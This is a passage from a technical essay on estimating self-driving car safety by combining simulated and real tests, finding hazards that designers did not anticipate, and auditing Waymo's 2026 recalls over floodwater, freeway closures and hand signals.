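Running many more simulations can shrink the first part of the variance to almost nothing, but the second part shrinks only with more real tests. An estimate from real tests alone has a variance of $\text{Var}(Y)/n$, so adding the simulator helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

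Suppose a car fails 400 of 10,000 simulated crossings, or 4 percent. In 200 paired crossings, it fails six in simulation and ten in reality, including the same six. The four additional real failures give a correction of 4/200, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 6 percent. The real tests alone give 5 percent. The combined estimate is higher because the car failed only 3 percent of the paired crossings in simulation, compared with 4 percent of all simulated crossings, which suggests that the paired crossings were slightly easier than average. The margin of error shrinks from about 3 points to 2, as if the team had run about 470 real tests instead of 200.

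The gain disappears if the simulated and real cars fail at different crossings. If the real car passed all six crossings that the simulated car failed, the estimate is still 6 percent, but its margin of error is 3.9 points, which is larger than it would be without the simulator.

Control variates reduce this risk by multiplying each simulated result by a factor $\beta$, so that the tester can use the simulator fully ($\beta = 1$), partly, or not at all ($\beta = 0$). With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

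$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19 percent of the original variance, so each real test does the work of about five. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75 percent, and one of 0.1 leaves 99 percent.

With pass-or-fail results and a very large number of simulations, fitting $\beta$ to the pairs gives the same answer as the pedestrian calculation, which estimated the real failure rate separately for simulated failures and simulated passes. With that approach, the tester can run extra track tests of simulated failures, as long as the cases within each group are chosen at random. The uncorrected formula for prediction-powered inference doesn't allow for this oversampling. Of the 23 track runs, six were unsafe in reality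 and eight in simulation, so the formula would give 0.02 + 6/23 − 8/23, a failure rate of minus 6.7 percent.

### How many real tests this saves

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, also provides confidence intervals that remain valid with few tests. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

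One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The team tested it on 60 of the physical objects and their simulated copies, and on up to 700 additional simulated objects. The width of the 90 percent confidence interval for its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The team estimates that this method reduces the number of real tests needed by more than 25 percent.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to cars. At NVIDIA, the researchers rebuilt recorded drives in a neural reconstruction simulator and ran the same driving policy there. For 138 drives through intersections, they compared the car's nearest distance to another vehicle in reality and in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.995. They then added 781 simulated drives that had no real counterpart. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real drives to estimate the average distance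 as precisely.

| System and measurement | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit of adding simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, nearest distance | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real drives |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | about 0.7 | Over 25% fewer real tests |
| Robot arm, general policy, four positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real tests |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
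| Robot arm, general policy, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The car result is by far the best, but it concerns an average distance, not a failure rate. Two cars can both keep an average of 10 metres from other vehicles even if only one of them occasionally hits something. Rare events are also harder to match than distances. When Luo and colleagues used a simulation that needs little computation to predict the results of a more demanding one at intersections, the correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within one second of a collision. They say their method estimates averages and leaves out the extreme outcomes that matter for safety.

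For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But training the model took 50 of the 200 pairs, which could then not be used in the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

Both methods also assume that the additional simulated cases come from the same population as the real ones. In the robot-arm study, the general policy's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the objects the team owned and 0.772 on the additional ones. The real score on the team's objects averaged 0.825, which is 0.005 higher than in simulation, so the formula gives 0.772 + 0.005, or about 0.78. Some of that drop is probably because the additional objects were harder. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call for larger collections of real objects with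 matching models.

### When the correction fails

With few pairs of real and simulated results, a tester can't tell whether the simulator is good enough to use. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed a version of prediction-powered inference that uses the pairs to estimate the best weight for the predictions. Earlier work had shown that this never does worse than real data alone when the number of pairs is very large. Mani and colleagues proved that with smaller samples, errors in the estimated weight can make the result worse than using real data alone. If the data follow a bell curve and predictions are unlimited, the method helps only when the correlation between predictions and real results exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs, 0.13 for 60 and 0.07 for 200.

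The tester doesn't know the true correlation either. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs. A team with 30 track runs may therefore have no sound basis for saying its simulator passes the threshold.

Small samples can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested the control-variate method on artificial data for which they knew the true average. In some settings, its intervals missed that average too often, and the problem grew as they added simulations. A tester with real data could not detect this, because the true average would be unknown. SureSim's intervals stayed valid. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), a paper on a competing method, describes this validity as SureSim's main strength, rather than the accuracy of its single best estimate.

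Reliable systems are also harder to evaluate this way. SureSim saved no real trials in the three easier positions, where the robot's real score averaged 0.983. The real results varied so little that the simulator had almost nothing to predict, and its errors added noise. The differences between real and simulated results had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real results alone. A vehicle nearly ready for the road should succeed far more often than this robot, so its real results should vary even less.

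When failures are rare, the pairs may contain none. If a car fails one crossing in 10,000, 200 random pairs have a 98 percent chance of including no real failure. The simulated car will probably pass all 200 as well, so every difference is zero. The formula then leaves the simulated failure rate uncorrected, and the variance calculated from the pairs is zero, as if the simulator were perfect. But 200 pairs without a disagreement are compatible with false confidence in up to 1.5 percent of cases, which is 150 times the failure rate the team wants to measure.

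Newer methods relax some of these requirements. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a model to predict real results from other data, such as tests of older software or drives in another city, so simulated and real cases no longer have to match one to one. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent. But the correction still needs real results for the current system, drawn at random from the conditions in which it will operate, and it has no information about cases missing from those results, such as a wheelchair behind a van.

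*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method for choosing which real tests to run. It learns from each real result where simulated failures are likely to be genuine, and picks the next test accordingly. It found up to twice as many real failures as random choice and other methods. Because the method favours failures, the share of chosen tests that fail does not give the real failure rate, just as it would not for a set of generated corner cases. To estimate that rate from the chosen tests, the tester must record how likely each case was to be chosen.

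For a known rare situation, it is more practical to stage it on a track than to wait for it to occur on the road. A team can run the wheelchair and van scenario with a dummy, say 100 times with randomly drawn speeds and gaps. It can then use the paired track and simulation results to correct the simulated failure probability for that situation, and multiply the corrected probability by the situation's exposure.

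Staging leaves the failure rate in ordinary crossings uncertain, and these make up 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters in the example. If the real car fails in one in 100,000 of the ordinary crossings that the simulated car passes, the total failure rate doubles. Ruling that out with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 real crossings without a failure, and a team can realistically collect that many only by driving on public roads.

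## Looking for hazards that the designers did not imagine

A failure-rate estimate leaves out every situation that the generator cannot produce. Running more tests or making the simulator more accurate doesn't add these situations, so testers have to look for the missing hazards in other ways.

### What a search cannot reach

Given enough runs, a search algorithm can find the hazardous situations in the operational design domain that its generator can express, but it can never find the others. Coverage is the share of the generator's possible cases that the tests have reached. Even full coverage without a failure is therefore no evidence about hazards the generator cannot express, because the test results would be the same however many such hazards existed.

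In the hesitating-pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues, $G$ was very small because only the pedestrian's starting delay, walking distance and pause could vary. A tester could try every combination without seeing a pedestrian who turns back, falls over, bends down to pick up a phone or uses a wheelchair. A fourth parameter could cover turning back, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing.

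Larger generators have similar gaps. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions from the public DeepScenario dataset with 282 real collisions in California involving cars in self-driving mode. DeepScenario used three strategies, including reinforcement learning, to find dangerous situations. But its generator had only two kinds of weather (sun and rain), two times of day, and no roadworks or potholes. It also made the road wet only when it was raining, so no search strategy could have found a failure on a wet road in sunshine.

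The mix of conditions in the simulated collisions differed significantly from the real mix. But the two sets looked similar when Song and colleagues measured how far each simulated collision was from the real ones. Their measure used five attributes they could extract from both datasets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. A hazard that depends on anything else, such as an unusual vehicle, would not increase the measured distance.

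### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers vehicles that have no broken part but can't handle some situation. ISO (2022) calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios directly and show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low.

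A scenario can be unknown in two ways. Before the pedestrian tests, nobody knew which starting delays would make Apollo come too close to the pedestrian. Those were unknown values of known parameters, and a search can find them. That search could not have found a person crawling across the road, which would have been an unknown kind of scenario. A developer can therefore move thousands of scenarios from unknown to known without finding a new kind.

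The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of progress. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, the size of each area in the standard represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. The risk from known scenarios has to be evaluated explicitly, while statistical testing has to support any claim that the risk from unknown ones is low. The standard doesn't give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

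### Surprises from known elements

One reply to the objection is that testers have to imagine only the elements of a situation, not how the system will fail. Nobody programmed the simulator to make Apollo's planner switch back and forth between yielding and going first, but an ordinary pedestrian with awkward timing was enough to expose this fault.

Evidence from Waymo suggests that many missing hazards are new arrangements of familiar things. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond. Engineers built the catalogue by combining types of road user, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls. They then reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on test drives in which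 a safety driver had taken over. The catalogue did not cover 106 of these collisions (25 percent).

Of those 106 events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Cars and driveways are familiar to designers, so a program that combined them more freely might have produced many of these cases. But combining elements freely soon produces more cases than anyone can run, so engineers have to decide which to leave out. Kusano and colleagues, for example, treat the number of additional lanes as unimportant when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane. Such decisions are usually sensible, but each depends on someone foreseeing what could matter.

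The pass rule also limits what a combination can reveal. If the car stops two metres from a wheelchair user but blocks the only ramp from the road to the pavement, a rule that measures only distance records a pass, even though the person cannot get off the road and away from traffic.

### What world models add

A world model can produce objects that nobody listed in advance. Waymo's model was trained on videos that go far beyond one fleet's recordings, so its $G$ is much larger than that of a scenario program. For example, it can simulate an encounter with an elephant without an engineer having to build the elephant first.

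People still decide which parts of $G$ to use, because they write the prompts, set the pass rule and choose which outputs to run. They could ask for 100,000 clips of ordinary streets without naming any hazards, in the hope that something unexpected turns up. But the usual checks might then reject a clip that contains a new hazard, because a road user who isn't in the requested layout looks like a generation error. If the pass rule counts only collisions, a clip in which the car drives over a fire hose at the scene of a fire passes. Before discarding rejected clips, a team should have someone watch a sample of them for plausible hazards.

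The training videos have gaps too. People are more likely to film a tornado than a wheelchair user waiting beside a blocked ramp, so the videos may include more tornadoes, even though they are rarer. Other hazards, such as black ice, an out-of-date map or a delayed message from a remote operator, leave little or no trace on video, so a model trained on video has little to learn them from.

### Structured hazard analysis and language models

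Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to its possible causes. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a checklist: the action may be absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, too long or stopped too early.

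For the action "brake for the wheelchair user", the last item suggests a new test. The car stops, the wheelchair passes so close to the bumper that the sensors lose sight of it, and the car sets off again. A test that ends when the car stops would miss this. STPA is limited to the controllers in the analysts' diagram. If they leave out the remote operator who can tell the car to proceed, they will also miss that operator's mistakes.

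Language models can do much of this work quickly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill every slot with a hazard or a reason why none applies, but its analysis still depends on the diagram.

The suggestions are often good. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios suggested by the model to be correct and useful. These figures don't measure how many hazards the model missed. The study's example also came from the standard STPA handbook, so the model may have seen a published analysis of it during training.

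*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared nine language models with experts. The researchers collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for industrial projects, all about a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. The models received details of each situation, such as the manoeuvre, weather and speeds, and had to describe the hazard and rate its risk. Another model scored the descriptions against the experts' versions from 0 to 1. The scores were close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but no higher than 0.2 for explaining how the fault would lead to danger in that situation. The models often left out important details of the scene.

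The language models were also poor at rating risk. The best one scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every risk class equal weight. The models put 14.9 percent of the cases that needed special safety measures in the class that needs none, and this rose to 41 percent when they were asked to write out their reasoning. A team that uses a language model to suggest hazards shouldn't use it to choose which ones to drop.

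The experts' analyses supplied all the situations in Wu and colleagues' study, so it doesn't test whether a model can think of one that the experts missed. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing this in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*. They asked language models to invent aviation incidents with a given outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and compared each one with the most similar real report in a set kept aside for testing. The best set-up matched real combinations of causes about as well as specialised search methods did. But an invented incident scores higher the more it resembles one that has already happened. Mascia and colleagues use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors, not a previously unknown way of failing.

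Asking several models may add less variety than it seems to. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controllers. The team then switched to comparing shared words, but a comparison by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than the word comparison did on losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints.

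Language models are a useful source of candidate hazards because an engineer can rule out a wrong suggestion in a few minutes or a few simulated runs, while a right one may reveal a fault. The absence of a hazard from the models' lists is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Crashes, incident reports and unusual fleet events

Real events don't depend on what the designers thought of. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. They reconstructed 72 of them and ran 91 simulations, each replacing one of the original drivers with Waymo's software.

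In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It prevented the collision in 82 percent of those and reduced its severity in another 10 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

For finding hazards, the selection of crashes matters more than these scores. Waymo's engineers used real crashes, but they filtered them. The study included only crashes that had an available map and a passenger vehicle among the first to collide. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the team also excluded crashes outside its operating domain at the time. This is reasonable for a claim about that domain, but a company that expands its service should look at the excluded crashes again.

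Police records also lack detail about the seconds before a crash, and some types of collision often go unreported. Kusano and colleagues therefore added video from studies of everyday driving, which includes near-crashes. Even complete records of human crashes would miss failures peculiar to machines, such as braking hard for a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van.

Incident reports fill part of this gap. California requires companies to report collisions involving their self-driving cars within ten days. In aviation, NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, so its database includes many events in which nobody was hurt. A robotaxi company could invite similar reports from safety drivers, remote staff, passengers and people who use wheelchairs. They may notice things that the car's software does not flag.

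Developers can use a fleet's recordings to find missing test scenarios before anything goes wrong. When Waymo prepared to expand from Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, surprising conflicts were too rare in its recordings to study directly, so engineers looked for situations that could lead to them. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The team added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

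Crash records can also shape a generator directly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a generator that follows real crashes through four stages, from a driver's intention to the collision, and compares its mix of 16 crash types with the real mix. This helps with realism and exposure, but even a perfect match across those types would not provide evidence about any other type of crash.

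### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team also needs some idea of how many new kinds of event are still to come. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and engineers have sorted them into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for undiscovered animal species, needs only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

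Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of events. If 40 kinds have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent.

This works because the last event in the log is of a new kind only if no other event shares its kind. That is true of exactly 40 of the 10,000 events, so if every order of arrival was equally likely, the last event would have been of a new kind 0.4 percent of the time.

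Even at that rate, a fleet that logs 100 unusual events a day would encounter a new kind about every two and a half days. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind could be harmless, such as an unusual costume, or it could be fatal.

The calculation assumes that the events are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A summer log from Phoenix doesn't show what a car will meet during winter in Oslo. Fifty reports of fallen branches from one storm are closer to one event than to 50. The log must also contain the unusual events, but a car that doesn't recognise something as unusual may never record it.

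The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a related measure to data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 categories, and also sorting them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly represented situations rose as the categories became finer. With still finer categories, about 95 percent of situations in use would fall into categories with fewer than five examples. A company could therefore improve its figure just by merging "empty wheelchair" with "occupied wheelchair".

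*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more useful rule, which is to count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. The paper also addresses the problem that an ordinary confidence bound is too optimistic when teams check their results repeatedly and stop when the number looks good.

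Their method works like a bet. To rule out a chance of 1 percent or more that the next session reveals a new kind of failure, a tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. The tester multiplies it by 1.01 after each session with no new kind of failure and by 0.01 after each session with one. If the chance is 1 percent or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. After 302 sessions in a row with nothing new, the stake reaches 20, and the tester can reject the 1 percent figure with 95 percent confidence. The full method combines many starting points and bet sizes, because new failures are common early in testing and would reduce a single stake to almost nothing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound that is valid only at one preset time.

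These formulas measure something different when applied to generated cases. *STADS* (2018) uses the Good–Turing estimate in fuzzing, where a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to software to find bugs. The estimate is then the chance that the next generated input will reveal something new. If a scenario program has 30 kinds of obstacle and has produced each one thousands of times, the estimate is zero. This tells the tester that the generator has run out of new kinds of obstacle, but nothing about what is on the road.

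### Testing the generator against later incidents

A direct way to test a team's imagination is to ask whether its generator could have produced an incident that had not yet happened when the team built it. The team first saves a dated copy of everything that determines the cases: the program, parameter ranges, object library, prompts, number of runs and pass rules. It then collects later incidents, including some from other companies. For each one, a person who did not work on the generator decides which of these descriptions fits:

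| Finding | Invented example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The planned tests included the incident and could have failed it | A wheelchair user comes out from behind a van at a tested speed | Check the simulator and how the team used the results |
| The ranges or prompts excluded it | An electric wheelchair moves at 12 km/h, but the tests stopped at 8 | Widen the ranges |
| The generator had no way to express it | An empty wheelchair rolls downhill into the road | Add it, and look for related gaps |
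| The tests included it, but the rule would have passed it | The car stops safely but blocks the ramp | Change the rule |

World models need a stricter version of this test, because once an incident is in the news, an engineer can write a prompt to simulate almost anything like it. Only prompts saved beforehand should count. The model's training must also have ended before the incident, or the model may have learned from footage of it.

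Waymo's review of 419 events is a close published equivalent. If the events are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share missing from the catalogue is about 21 to 30 percent. But the events came from Waymo's own test drives, and the study does not describe an outside judge or a frozen copy of the catalogue. After adding the missing scenarios, Waymo needed later events to test the catalogue again, and the failures behind its 2026 recalls are obvious candidates.

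A small test can't establish much. Even if a generator could have produced all of 20 later incidents, it could still miss as many as 14 percent of incidents overall.

### Is there a scientific basis without a coverage criterion?

In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, 肖 (2026) interviewed Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Sifakis, who advises a Chinese ride-hailing company with its own robotaxi plans, dismissed claims of safety based on 10 billion or more simulated miles. He said such figures are meaningless unless companies relate them to real driving and state the weather, road and vehicle conditions. More fundamentally, he argued that engineers have no coverage criterion for self-driving cars, meaning no way to show that tests have covered all possible dangerous situations, and therefore no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi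 safe.

Ordinary software has coverage measures, such as the share of the code that the tests have run. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) explains why these don't work for learned driving systems, whose behaviour depends largely on training data. A typical neural network performs the same operations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can run all of its code.

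Sifakis also said that a self-driving car performs about 15 manoeuvres. He said engineers can verify these one at a time, but that verifying the combinations is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, even without variations in weather or other road users.

He is right that nobody can prove complete coverage of an open road. But his comparison overstates how complete ordinary software testing is, because running every line of code doesn't reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot. The best answer is to replace the claim of completeness with the probability that the car will meet something the tests did not cover, given for a stated domain and at a stated confidence.

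In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) grouped highway recordings into categories and calculated how much data a team needs to see every category above a chosen frequency. For a single category that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, about 30,000 independent scenarios give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The categories are again the weakness, because the model used only the positions and speeds of vehicles and assigned every scenario to the nearest existing category. A mattress on the road would appear only in how cars swerved around it.

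Random testing in real operation does not need categories. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the whole operational design domain. If 3,000 such scenarios contain no failure, the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, whether or not anyone has named the hazards. This gives a claim about risk a scientific basis, although Zhao and colleagues find that neither this approach nor scenario-based testing is always better.

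*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if very many rare conditions can trigger failures, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles. If ten kinds of hazard cause all the failures equally often, a million miles of driving will almost certainly reveal all ten. If 1,000 kinds cause them, the same distance will reveal only about 95, and fixing those leaves roughly 90 percent of the risk. Both drives produce about 100 failures, but the Good–Turing estimate of the risk from unseen hazards, as a share of the total, is close to zero in the first case and about 90 percent in the second.

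## Comparing the tested hazards with failures on the road

When a car fails on a public road, engineers get a test case that nobody on the test team chose. They can use it to fix the car and to audit the simulated tests that the car passed before release, by working out why those tests did not reveal the problem.

### Four questions to ask after an incident

If a robotaxi hits a wheelchair user who comes out from behind a van in low sun, the auditors need the car's log of the incident, the original test results, and the frozen copy of the generator and pass rules described in the previous section.

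They first check whether the catalogue included the hazard, and then whether it included this combination of conditions. The team may have tested wheelchair users at noon and ordinary pedestrians in low sun, but never a wheelchair user in low sun. Even if the ranges allowed the combination, random sampling may have missed it. If the car fails in a share $v$ of the allowed cases, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the failure is $(1-v)^n$. With $v$ at 0.5 percent, the chance is 37 percent for 200 tests and less than 1 percent for 1,000 tests.

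To test whether the simulator was faithful in these conditions, the auditors recreate the incident and run it several times with the software that failed. If the simulated car also hits the wheelchair user, the simulator could have revealed the problem. If it stops every time, the simulator gives false confidence. The simulator has to generate new sensor data for these runs, because if the auditors feed in the detections from the car's log, the planner will probably repeat its mistake however badly the simulator renders glare. They should also keep the simulator's settings from before the incident, because almost any simulator can reproduce a known crash after enough adjustment.

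Finally, they check the pass criterion, because the simulated car may have done exactly what the real one did and still passed.

If these checks find no gap, the tests should have shown a failure, and the auditors need to find out what people did with the result. The team may have skipped the test on the final software version, or a manager may have judged the failure too rare to delay the release.

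Answering all four questions is useful even when the first reveals a gap. For example, if the simulator makes glare too weak, adding the missing wheelchair case will only produce another misleading pass.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

The clips Waymo published in February 2026 included a simulated cul-de-sac under stagnant water. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. The car was then swept into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts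 Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Someone at Waymo had clearly thought of flooded streets by February, and the company's generator could simulate one. But the published clip doesn't show that Waymo included flooded roads in its test catalogue or used them in a release test.

The combination of conditions also differed, because cars usually drive slowly in a cul-de-sac, whereas the filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", on which the car "may slow but not stop". On a wet road with a friction of 0.4, a car needs about 41 metres to brake from 40 mph but only 6 metres from 15 mph, not counting reaction time. On the faster road, it has to judge the water from about seven times as far away. Stopping there also carries a greater risk of being hit from behind, which may be why the software behaved differently on such roads, but Waymo left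 the filing's field for the cause blank.

The real car detected the water, so a simulator that made water easy to see would not by itself explain the failure. Depth and force are more likely to matter. Ten centimetres of muddy water can look much like a metre of it, and if a simulator draws water as a surface with no physical effect, the simulated car can drive through any depth unharmed.

In a simulator like that, the car would pass under a rule that counts only collisions. It would also pass under a rule that requires it to slow down for water, because it did slow down. A ban on entering any water would be too strict, since the car would stop for puddles. A workable rule sets a maximum depth and specifies what the car must do when it can't tell how deep the water is.

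As an interim remedy, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes on the day of the incident to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The permanent remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). On 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road, this time in Atlanta, Transport Topics reports.

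Restrictions like these need separate tests, because a simulation that starts with the car approaching the water can't show whether the forecast and the map would have kept it off that road.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the Bay Area events happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

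These two explanations require different tests. If the software didn't recognise the zone, the simulated zones may have been too tidy, with clean cones at regular intervals, or the catalogue may have lacked certain layouts. A mistake about priorities would appear only in a test that combines a closed lane with another hazard. A car could pass 500 tests with closed lanes and 500 with stalled vehicles, and still drive between the cones when a stalled vehicle blocks the open lane. Even a combined test might pass that manoeuvre if only collisions count as failures.

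Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a single confusing closure can cause the same failure in every car that reaches it. When auditors estimate how many cases a catalogue lacks, they should count different closures rather than cars. The filing doesn't give the number of closures.

By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless vehicles. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. These incidents led to one of two recalls in November. Each recall appears to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's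 driverless vehicles.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States.

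Waymo had known about this hazard since the spring, so an auditor would expect to find it in the autumn catalogue and could concentrate on the combinations, the simulator and the pass rule. The auditor should also ask how the team tested the June update. Replaying the 13 spring events until the new software passes them all shows little about how it would handle other layouts. The team would do better to develop the fix using the Phoenix events, keep the Bay Area events for a final check, and then generate new closures that resemble neither.

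Road data takes time to show whether a fix has worked. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's recall filing, which describes a software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Before the update there had been eight incidents in 37 days, or one every 4.6 days. Even if the update had no effect, there was a 52 percent chance of three days without an incident. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without one to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. That assumes independent incidents and steady freeway mileage, so clustered incidents would require a longer wait.

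Another freeway incident in November is a better candidate for a hazard that designers might overlook. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo car that tried to get past a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a rolling roadblock, a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. There are no cones or signs, and the closure moves with the police car. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, and an engineer from elsewhere might not have either. But police there use it regularly, so a test team could have learned about it by asking them.

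### Hand signals and school buses

The other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

A test that ends when the car stops for the officer would miss this kind of failure. In a longer test, a bus could pass between the car and the officer, and the car would have to remember the last signal until the officer is visible again.

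Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's software update solved the problem, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

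In the flood, hand-signal and school-bus failures, the car's first response was at least partly correct, but it then did something wrong. A simulated case that ends at the first correct response would record all three as passes. Auditors can check for this weakness with little effort by running a sample of old passes for 30 seconds beyond their original end.

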